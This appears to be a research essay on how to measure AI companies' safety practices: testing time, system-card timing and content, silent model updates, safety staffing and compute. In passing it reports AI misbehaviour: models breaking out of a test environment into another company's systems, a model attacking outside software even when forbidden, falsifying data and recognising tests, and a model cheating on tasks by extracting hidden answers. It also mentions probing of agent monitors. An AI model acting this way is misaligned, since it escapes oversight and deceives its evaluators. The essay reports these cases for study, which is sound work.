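Almost all the published testing periods are for outside evaluators, so we can infer little from them about how long companies test their own models. Much of that work is now automated, as OpenAI argued in 2025. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which a thousand chips could complete in a little over eight days. OpenAI also says that its newer attack programs find more weaknesses with the same amount of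 computing, so computing hours are not comparable from year to year either.

Automation should shorten some tests, especially repeats of known attacks. It helps less when nobody yet knows what to look for. In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

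Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, and many of these are variants of existing models. OpenAI (2026) generally treated its safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computing power for each answer, and tested Pro separately only in certain cases. Later that year, it skipped one set of biological tests for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because Luna had scored below an earlier model on easier tests. Both decisions may be reasonable, but they can lower the average testing time per model. Suppose a company tests one model for 20 days, and the next year tests its main model for 20 days and three variants for two days each. Its average falls from 20 days to 6.5, even though it tested its main model for just as long and its total testing time rose to 26 days.

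The total time an evaluator spends testing each year can rise while the time it spends on each model falls, particularly if its staff does not grow. METR's published work on OpenAI's models in 2025 adds up to about nine weeks, spread over four releases.

Even the release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited launch to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, with general release planned for the following weeks. Testing between the two releases counts as pre-release only if the testing window ends at general release. A researcher has to choose which date ends the window and use the same rule for every model.

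The published testing windows are a selected sample. miclchen could include only evaluations with a published duration and warns that many had none. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company requires outside evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

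This selection could bias the figures in either direction. Companies have a reason to publish long testing windows and leave out short ones, but evaluators tend to mention time when explaining why their results are limited, which would make short windows more likely to appear. Requiring every system card to state each evaluator's dates would remove both biases.

### What short windows miss

According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They have time to try simple prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse existing tools, but usually not to design new tests, build the software a model needs to perform at its full ability, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability, which is the most serious error in safety testing. They may also overstate a danger that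 further tests would have ruled out.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop. OpenAI reports that UK AISI did not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra during long tasks. The institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulated cybersecurity exercises, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. When OpenAI published the results, UK AISI was still trying to find out whether Astra did this only because it had recognised the simulation.

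Apollo's work on Astra shows that a short test can produce reassuring results that are weak evidence of how a model behaves. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned against treating such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour. Apollo had only three days for testing, with fast access on two of them. Astra's written reasoning also included signs that it had identified the situation as a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting.

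As models become able to work on their own for longer, each trial takes longer. OpenAI's staff asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. It broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and into the official version after another 12. Anyone who stopped the trial after a day would have recorded a failure. An evaluator with three days could run several such trials at once, but could not finish one, change the set-up and run it again, because two 41-hour trials would take 82 hours.

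Extra time would not solve every problem. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. With more time, METR might have been able to write tasks that are harder to cheat on, but running the same tasks for another month would not have resolved the ambiguity.

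The best evidence would come from an evaluator that kept testing after release and reported which dangers it found only then. GPT-4o's outside testing continued for more than a month after launch, so a list of findings by date could have shown what testers had missed by the earlier deadline. Without such comparisons, the evidence shows that short testing periods leave tests unfinished and conclusions uncertain, but not how many serious dangers went undetected before release as a result.

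### Better units than days

Evaluator-hours would measure effort more directly:

evaluator-hours = number of evaluators × hours each spends testing the model

Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 evaluator-hours. Five people working for one week would put in 200 evaluator-hours, but counting days would make their project look only a third as large. Evaluator-hours leave out automated work, so evaluators should publish their computing use separately. They should also report how much of the model they could examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels for describing this access, from sending the model questions to inspecting and modifying its internal workings.

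The share of planned tests that the evaluator completes is harder to collect but closer to what matters:

completion rate = tests completed ÷ tests planned before access began

Suppose an evaluator plans 12 tests of one model and completes nine, a rate of 75%. The next model has more dangerous abilities, so the evaluator plans 20 tests and completes ten in the same number of days. The rate falls to 50%, even though the evaluator did slightly more testing. The completion rate therefore partly adjusts for how capable a model is.

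An evaluator could raise the rate by planning fewer tests, just as a company could by promising fewer, so the evaluator should file its plan with a third party before it learns the dates. It should also record which tests it ran on the version the company released.

Testing just before release may become less important. After the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, long before the public can use it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement of this kind. There would then be no pre-release testing window to measure, but evaluators could still report their hours and the share of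 planned tests they had finished.

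## Whether safety reports appear, when, and what they contain

Outsiders learn about most pre-release tests from system cards, so a late card leaves them without that information while the model is newest and least understood. Lateness is simple to calculate, because releases and cards usually have dates:

lag = date of the first published card − date of release

The lag is zero if the model and its card appear on the same day and negative if the card comes first. It measures only disclosure, since a company may test a model thoroughly and publish the results late, or publish weak results promptly.

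### Choosing the dates and the models

As with testing windows, whether a report is late depends on which stage of a release it is measured from. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a report on it in mid-April. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which Google updated on 9 May, still describes the model as a preview and says that the company's detailed technical reports follow general availability. The April report was therefore about three weeks late measured from the launch, but early measured from general availability.

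For a public preview, the launch is the better starting point for measuring the safety report's lag, because anyone can misuse the model from that day. A release to a few vetted partners is harder to classify, because it exposes fewer people to the model and the company may be using it to improve the safeguards before a wider release. Counting only from the partner release would penalise the company for its caution, so it is best to report the lags from both the partner release and the wider release.

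A report's publication date should be the date of its first version. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives only the date of each card's latest update, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. A researcher who mistook this for the publication date would conclude that the card appeared about three months after the model's release, instead of three weeks. An update date is still useful as the latest possible date for the first version.

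The researcher must also decide which models should have a safety report. At the White House in July 2023, several leading companies promised reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Under that wording, a company could argue that a particular model does not qualify. A stricter approach is to include every general-purpose model that beats the company's earlier models on a benchmark chosen in advance.

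### The 2025 cases

In early February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its system card about three weeks later. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, mention the delay but quote no explanation from OpenAI. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had not published one a week later.

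OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April without a card, saying it was "not a frontier model". According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

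These cases are good evidence that companies were not keeping up with their own reporting promises. They are weaker evidence about testing, because Google and Hendrycks both said tests had taken place. The role of competition is also uncertain. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first and that safety standards were falling across the industry. That pressure would explain the late reports, but so would Google's practice of reporting after general availability and OpenAI's narrow view of which models need a card.

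### Models that never get a card

The table shows how the four cases stood on 17 July 2025, when Nolan's article appeared.

| Model | Release | Report | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early February | Late February | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | Mid-April | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | Mid-April | None | More than 13 weeks |
| Grok 4 | Early July | None | More than 1 week |

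The two models with reports have an average lag of three weeks. This average leaves out the two models with no report, which makes the companies look better than they were. A company could even improve its average by never publishing its most overdue report.

Statisticians call such cases censored observations, meaning the event had not happened by the time the researcher stopped watching. Grok 4's final lag is unknown, but it is longer than a week. Even if both missing cards had appeared the next day, the average lag for all four models would have been about five weeks (3 + 3 + 13 + 1, divided by 4).

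The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, makes fuller use of this information. At each point when a card appears, it compares the number of new cards (*d*) with the number of models still waiting just before then (*n*):

share still without a card = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over all such points

Three of the four models had been out for at least three weeks, and two of them received a card at about that point. The estimated share still without a card after three weeks is therefore 1 − 2/3, or one third. Without the censored cases, the estimate would be zero.

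xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. The average for models with cards then rose from three weeks to four, although nothing about the earlier reports had changed. GPT-4.1 is different because OpenAI had ruled out a separate card. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the models still waiting have the same prospects as the rest, so researchers should report models that companies have declined to document as a separate share.

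### The 2026 releases

Lags for some of the latest models are much shorter:

| Model | Limited release | General release | Report | Lag from limited release | Lag from general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 9 July | 14 July | 6 days | 5 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | By 13 October | 13 days at most | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | None listed by 23 November | More than 26 days | More than 13 days |
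| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | – | 17 November | 17 November | – | None |

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on time, on the day the models became available to paying users and developers. Rojas (2026) confirms the date in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Google's record is mixed. It first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). When it opened the model to everyone, it published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon also went first to selected cyber defenders, while Google gathered feedback and worked on its safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Almost two weeks after *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general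 release, Google DeepMind's list of model cards had none for Carbon, though Google may have published a report elsewhere.

xAI was late again, though by days instead of weeks. The release dates for Grok 4.5 come from Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on a news site that appears to use AI writers, so they need confirmation.

Anthropic probably published its system cards when it launched the models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and its cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are dated 24 July and 1 September. In the Claude Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it is "releasing" the model, which suggests that the card and the model appeared together, but the date on a card's cover is not independent evidence of the release date. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* also examines Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark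 model. That report counts towards the number of reports but not towards the lags, because reliable dates for the report and the model's release are not available.

Long delays therefore seem to have become less common at the largest companies, but some reports are still late. The improvement may be smaller than it looks in the two tables, because the 2025 cases drew attention for their late or missing reports, while the 2026 models are simply recent ones. A fair comparison would include every qualifying release in both years.

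### From a habit to a duty

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish risk summaries by a model's release. The EU Code also requires reporting, but mainly to the AI Office. Publishing a card on time was voluntary in early 2025. It is now weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because the company may only be avoiding a penalty. Lateness has become more serious. If SB 53 covers Grok 4.5, a five-day delay could break the law.

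The law does not explain all of the improvement. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, six weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Google's list gives the same date for the model card. But the EU Code was already in place, and Google may have been preparing for both.

The new rules also define more firmly which models need a report. California and the EU mainly require risk disclosure for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A company can no longer avoid a report just by saying that a model is not at the frontier. But outsiders often can't check whether a model is above the threshold, because companies seldom publish how much computation they used. Outsiders also have to work out whether a release to a few partners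 triggers the legal deadline for a report.

A deadline also gives companies a reason to publish an incomplete report on time and fill in the rest later. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Researchers comparing the content of cards should therefore use the release-day version and record later additions separately.

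### What the cards contain

A safety report can be published on time and still contain little information. Nolan and Kahn write that critics found Meta's safety report for Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail.

xAI's cards changed in emphasis during 2026. It opened xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, by explaining that the document would assess the model's safety in terms of malicious use and loss of control. Three months later, in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company (now trading as SpaceXAI) described the card's "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities. Results for coding, office work, AI research and search run from page 5 to page 14, and the safety results take up about seven pages after that. The table of contents has no section on outside testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has such a section, and OpenAI's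 card for GPT-6 Astra has several. This doesn't prove that xAI did fewer safety tests on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.20, but the later card gives safety less prominence.

A more demanding test is whether readers can follow the company's reasoning. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that a serious card should let them trace the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI reports that the model scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It concludes that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is "sub-threshold", but the section doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't check whether the score supports the conclusion.

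Researchers could score this by checking whether the card gives four things for each danger listed in a company's framework: a test result, the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk. If the framework listed four dangers, there would be 16 items, and a card with 12 of them would score 75%. Because the list comes from the framework, a company could not raise its score by leaving a danger out of the card. If it also removed the danger from the framework, researchers could keep using the old list.

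A full card can also reveal a broken commitment. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts that xAI disclosed a dishonesty rate above its own limit in the card for Grok Code Fast 1, along with reasons for thinking the release was low-risk.

### Why page counts mislead

Page counts are easy to collect, but they are an unreliable measure of a card's depth because much of a long card may be routine. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the GPT-6.2 card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips material that had to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looked exactly as expected. Another review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, passes over parts of a 319-page card because they had changed little since earlier models. Those parts may still matter, because a repeated test can show that a danger has not grown. But they add pages without adding much new information, so a card that is longer than the previous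 one doesn't necessarily reflect more safety work.

Length also depends on how a company packages its documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card for details of data processing, hardware and software, and that card refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the same subjects. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published its assessment of severe risks separately from the model card, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so a researcher who counted only the model card's pages would miss most of the relevant material.

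OpenAI covers some models in addenda rather than full cards. Its list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, describes the report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Someone who counted only full cards would classify Terra as undocumented, and a page count would make its documentation look thin even if most of the Astra results also applied to it.

Counting safety terms has similar problems, because a keyword search would count even a general warning as safety information. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested the model or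 when its safeguards failed.

### Whether the card describes the model in use

Even a detailed card published promptly may not describe the system that people use a month later. Companies can retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or adjust the filters around it without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users but that the company does not disclose. Zhu's silent revisions, by contrast, are changes to the text of a framework.

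Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their models to developers online, using 29 questions on subjects such as version names, records of changes and safety evaluations. They answered each question from public documents or ordinary access to the models. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
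| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the tested version is the one in use | 0 |

Most of the companies publish substantial results, but outsiders cannot tell whether those results apply to the version of the model they are using. In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a version with a specific date in its name, but OpenAI does not say in the card which dated version produced the results.

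Anthropic is the only company that names the exact version, and it only partly meets the criterion. It says it ran its evaluations on the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions. SpaceXAI similarly says that most of its results come from the final version of Grok 4.5. Outsiders cannot verify either company's statement.

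It is technically possible to let people check whether a model has changed. Replicate, a service that runs other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so anyone who tests a version can record the code and check later that the service is still running the same one. Independent testing could also help, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking, explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products.

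The scorecard has limits as evidence. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. It also covers a single period, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved or declined. For that, Abraham and Bucknall suggest tracking several gaps over time, including the share of versions in use that have no entry in the company's record of changes:

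coverage gap = versions without an entry ÷ all versions in use

DeepSeek ran ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months, but it listed all ten in its release notes, so they would not add to the gap. An unannounced eleventh release would add to it, and researchers would have to monitor the models continuously to find it because it would not appear in the company's own records.

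## Safety staff, spending and computing power

Companies describe their safety tests in system cards, but rarely disclose how many people worked on them or what they cost. A company could easily count its safety staff, add up their budgets and record how much computing power they use, but the main developers publish almost none of this. Outsiders rely mostly on one well-documented pledge, former employees, journalists' estimates and surveys that companies answer selectively.

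### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is computing power, mainly specialised chips). Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

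One of these people said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described several possible ways to interpret it. The table applies them to an imaginary company that had secured 100 units of compute by the date of the pledge. The exact split in the last row is only an example.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
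| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the final year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That falls far short of the pledge on the first two readings, but on the last one the team could have been on schedule when it closed. The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the imaginary company's total grew to 500 units, the 20 promised units would be only 4% of it. A company could therefore keep such a pledge in full and still give safety a small and shrinking share of its compute.

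OpenAI also disputes who was to receive the compute. In a letter later in 2024, it wrote that it had committed the compute to AI safety, and denied having promised it to the Superalignment team. On that view, other teams could use it, and the four years run until July 2027. Outsiders have no way to check. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI no points on the nine compute indicators, one of which covers how a company divides compute among its teams.

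The testimony is good evidence that the team got much less than it expected. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Kahn's sources, all anonymous, agreed on the main point. The testimony is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standards fell. Five of the sources said that the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. If that person is right, OpenAI raised its standard on paper in 2023 but never met it, so its practice did not fall from a higher level. If the problems did get worse after November, the timing suggests that internal politics was a cause, alongside competition. Several sources said that after Sutskever withdrew, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share of compute.

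### Departures and dissolved teams

By May 2024, OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike, according to Kahn. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Some people may be included in both counts.

Even an exact count of departures would not show whether a company had fewer safety staff, because it leaves out new arrivals. If ten people leave a group of 40 and 20 join, the group has grown to 50, though news coverage will probably have focused on the ten who left. A count also gives a new recruit the same weight as a chief scientist. Since AI researchers change jobs often, it would be useful to compare the departure rate among safety staff with the rate in the rest of the company.

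Departures are more informative when people explain them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. These statements are first-hand evidence of commercial pressure, although people who resign in protest are not typical of those who stay. People who left silently may also have been dissatisfied, because OpenAI's leaving agreements at the time barred criticism of the company and allowed it to take back departing employees' shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing its paperwork.

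A dissolved team is even harder to interpret. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was reassigning them within the company, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. OpenAI may have kept all 25 on the same research in other teams, or it may have cut its safety staff by moving them to product work. The kind of safety work may also have changed, as Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theories about controlling future ones.

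Suppose a company closes a safety team of 50. Ten people leave, and the other 40 join product teams, where each spends 60% of their time on safety. A count of safety team members would fall from 50 to zero, and a count of departures would show a loss of ten. But safety work would have fallen from 50 full-time equivalents to 24. To measure this, a researcher would have to follow the same people for about a year and ask what they now work on.

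Counting team names can also overstate growth in safety work. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI listed at least eight safety subteams and projects, on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and dangerous-capability testing. That is many more names than in 2023, but the increase could reflect growth, a finer division of the same work or a fuller answer.

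### Headcounts in 2026

The institute's questionnaire included a direct request for the number of technical staff on each company's safety research teams. Five companies returned the questionnaire:

| Company | Teams it named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with their subteams | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | Not given |
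| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer | – |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |

The only number comes from Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer. xAI did not reply, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

The best-known estimate of safety staffing, which the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) called "a rough estimate", appears in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. It gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. According to the digest, Olson did not disclose a counting method or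 define a safety role. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude, since even if the true number were twice as high, about 7% of staff would work on safety. But there is no earlier count by the same method, so it can't show whether the share has risen or fallen.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an outside count of the whole field, includes a comparison over time. It put the number of full-time equivalents in technical AI safety at 604, across companies, non-profits and other organisations. A model from 2022 had predicted 484 for 2025, so the field appears to have grown faster than expected, though the new dataset may also be more complete. The author estimated staff at large companies partly from their published research and acknowledged that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be too low. Another version of the same analysis gives a total of 620, so mixing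 figures from the two versions could create apparent growth of almost 3% within a single year's data.

### What counts as safety work

Companies reported different kinds of work in their answers to the institute's questionnaire. The institute asked about teams researching problems such as how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Z.ai reported a team for immediate product safety, which blocks harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards, and Meta included a security team.

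Security staff, content moderators and alignment researchers could each reasonably be counted as safety staff or left out. Security staff prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but they also protect trade secrets, and a company with no interest in safety would still employ them. Content moderators prevent harm, but mostly not the catastrophic kind that safety frameworks address. Alignment research aims to make models do what people intend, which often improves the product too, because customers want a model that follows instructions. One could count only work that the company would not have done for commercial reasons, but outsiders can rarely tell which work that is.

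Whether a company's safety staff has grown or shrunk can depend on who is counted. Suppose a company has 40 people on alignment and dangerous-capability testing, 30 on security and 30 on content moderation. A year later it has 30, 60 and 60. Its safety staff has fallen by a quarter, from 40 to 30, if only the first group counts, but has risen by half, from 100 to 150, if all three do.

Safety work is also harder to measure when it is spread across other teams. A count of full-time safety staff leaves out a product engineer who spends one day a week on safeguards, while a count of full-time equivalents includes that engineer as 0.2. OpenAI has argued that responsible development requires safety work that is "tightly integrated" with its other work. This may well be good practice, since safety staff who work alongside developers can influence a model early, but it also makes cuts to safety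 work easier to miss.

Reporting each category separately would avoid most of these problems. The Future of Life Institute came close to this when it asked companies to distinguish product safety from longer-term research and to count each person once, under their main team. If the large developers answered that question every year, their answers would be the best available series on staffing.

### Budgets and computing power

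There is no public figure for the total safety budget of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, or for the share of compute that any of them now gives to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on all nine compute indicators in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the staff who develop and release their main model.

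Even a detailed account of costs may not show how much a company spends on safety. IBM, the most transparent company in the index, estimated that one of its models cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final main training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. The estimate has no separate figure for safety. Much of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests happens in the later stage, along with work that makes the model more useful.

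The sums that companies announce are mostly for work outside the company. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that UK AISI created. The following month its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. The $1 billion also covers health research, and the resilience work includes technical standards and testing as well as safety research. Neither figure measures what OpenAI spends on the safety of its own models.

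Spending is also an ambiguous measure, because a company that finds a cheaper way to run the same tests will spend less without taking fewer precautions. Compliance spending was similarly ambiguous in environmental research.

### Publications and other proxies

Researchers without internal figures can look at what safety staff produce. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, and then estimated how each company's safety share changed over time.

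The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. This is close to the opposite of the companies' reputations, but the measure has serious problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program did not search. Moving more safety work there over the years would lower Anthropic's measured share even if its researchers wrote just as much. The same could happen to OpenAI, which opened a separate alignment blog in December 2025. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's product side may have become more vocal.

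The level of safety's share of published research is as unreliable as its trend. Companies seldom publish research that would help rivals build better models, so published work overstates safety's share of research on language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. The analysis counts a short post as much as a year-long project. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap. Finke describes the analysis as accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what matters.

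Job advertisements are an early sign of what kind of staff a company wants. But one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a company replacing people who have left will advertise as much as one that is growing. Profiles on professional networking sites show who works where, but people update them late and choose their own titles, so an employee who starts to call herself a "safety engineer" adds to the count without changing her work. All three proxies are better for checking a company's own figures than for replacing them.

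### Absolute and capability-relative measures

Reports in March 2026 said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce that year, as Mentat noted. If its safety staff stayed at about 200, their share would nearly halve although nobody had left. A company can even hire many more safety staff and still reduce their share:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 |
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
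| Safety share | 10% | 5% |

The company could truthfully say that it had doubled its safety staff, and a critic could truthfully say that it had halved the share of its workforce devoted to safety. The share is the better guide to the company's priorities. The number is the better guide to how much safety work it can do, since two hundred researchers don't become less able because the company has hired more sales staff. Neither figure shows whether the work is enough for the models the company is building, which is a matter of adequacy:

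adequacy = safety effort ÷ effort that the models' danger requires

An adequacy of 1 would mean that the effort was just sufficient. Nobody knows the denominator, which is the amount of work it would take to make the most capable models safe. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it said that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it graded had a public plan that put numbers on the risk of losing control of such systems. People also disagree about the denominator. Someone who thinks that existing methods will work on future models would say that the required effort is modest. One reader of Finke's analysis argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction, in which case hiring more people to do it would barely raise adequacy.

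A trend is easier to estimate than a level, because it requires only the growth of the denominator:

new adequacy ÷ old adequacy = growth in effort ÷ growth in required effort

If safety effort doubles, adequacy falls whenever the required effort more than doubles. Researchers can then use a stand-in for the growth in required effort. The next table does this for the company above, with invented figures for compute and capability:

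| Stand-in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | 1,000 staff | 4,000 staff | 4 times | Falls by 50% |
| Research compute | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 times | Falls by 80% |
| Capability, by length of task | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 times | Falls by 75% |
| Capability, by test score | 60% | 75% | 1.25 times | Rises by 60% |

Company size is the easiest measure to find, but it has the weakest connection to danger. A company might hire thousands of people to sell or support a model that poses no new risk, or use AI to build more dangerous models with fewer employees.

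Research compute is a more relevant measure, because companies use it to make their models more capable. A ratio of safety compute to research compute would also show how a company divides the resource its teams compete for most. But outsiders usually know only total compute, which includes the chips used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. It has no clear estimate for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab, because their parent companies also use chips for cloud services and other products.

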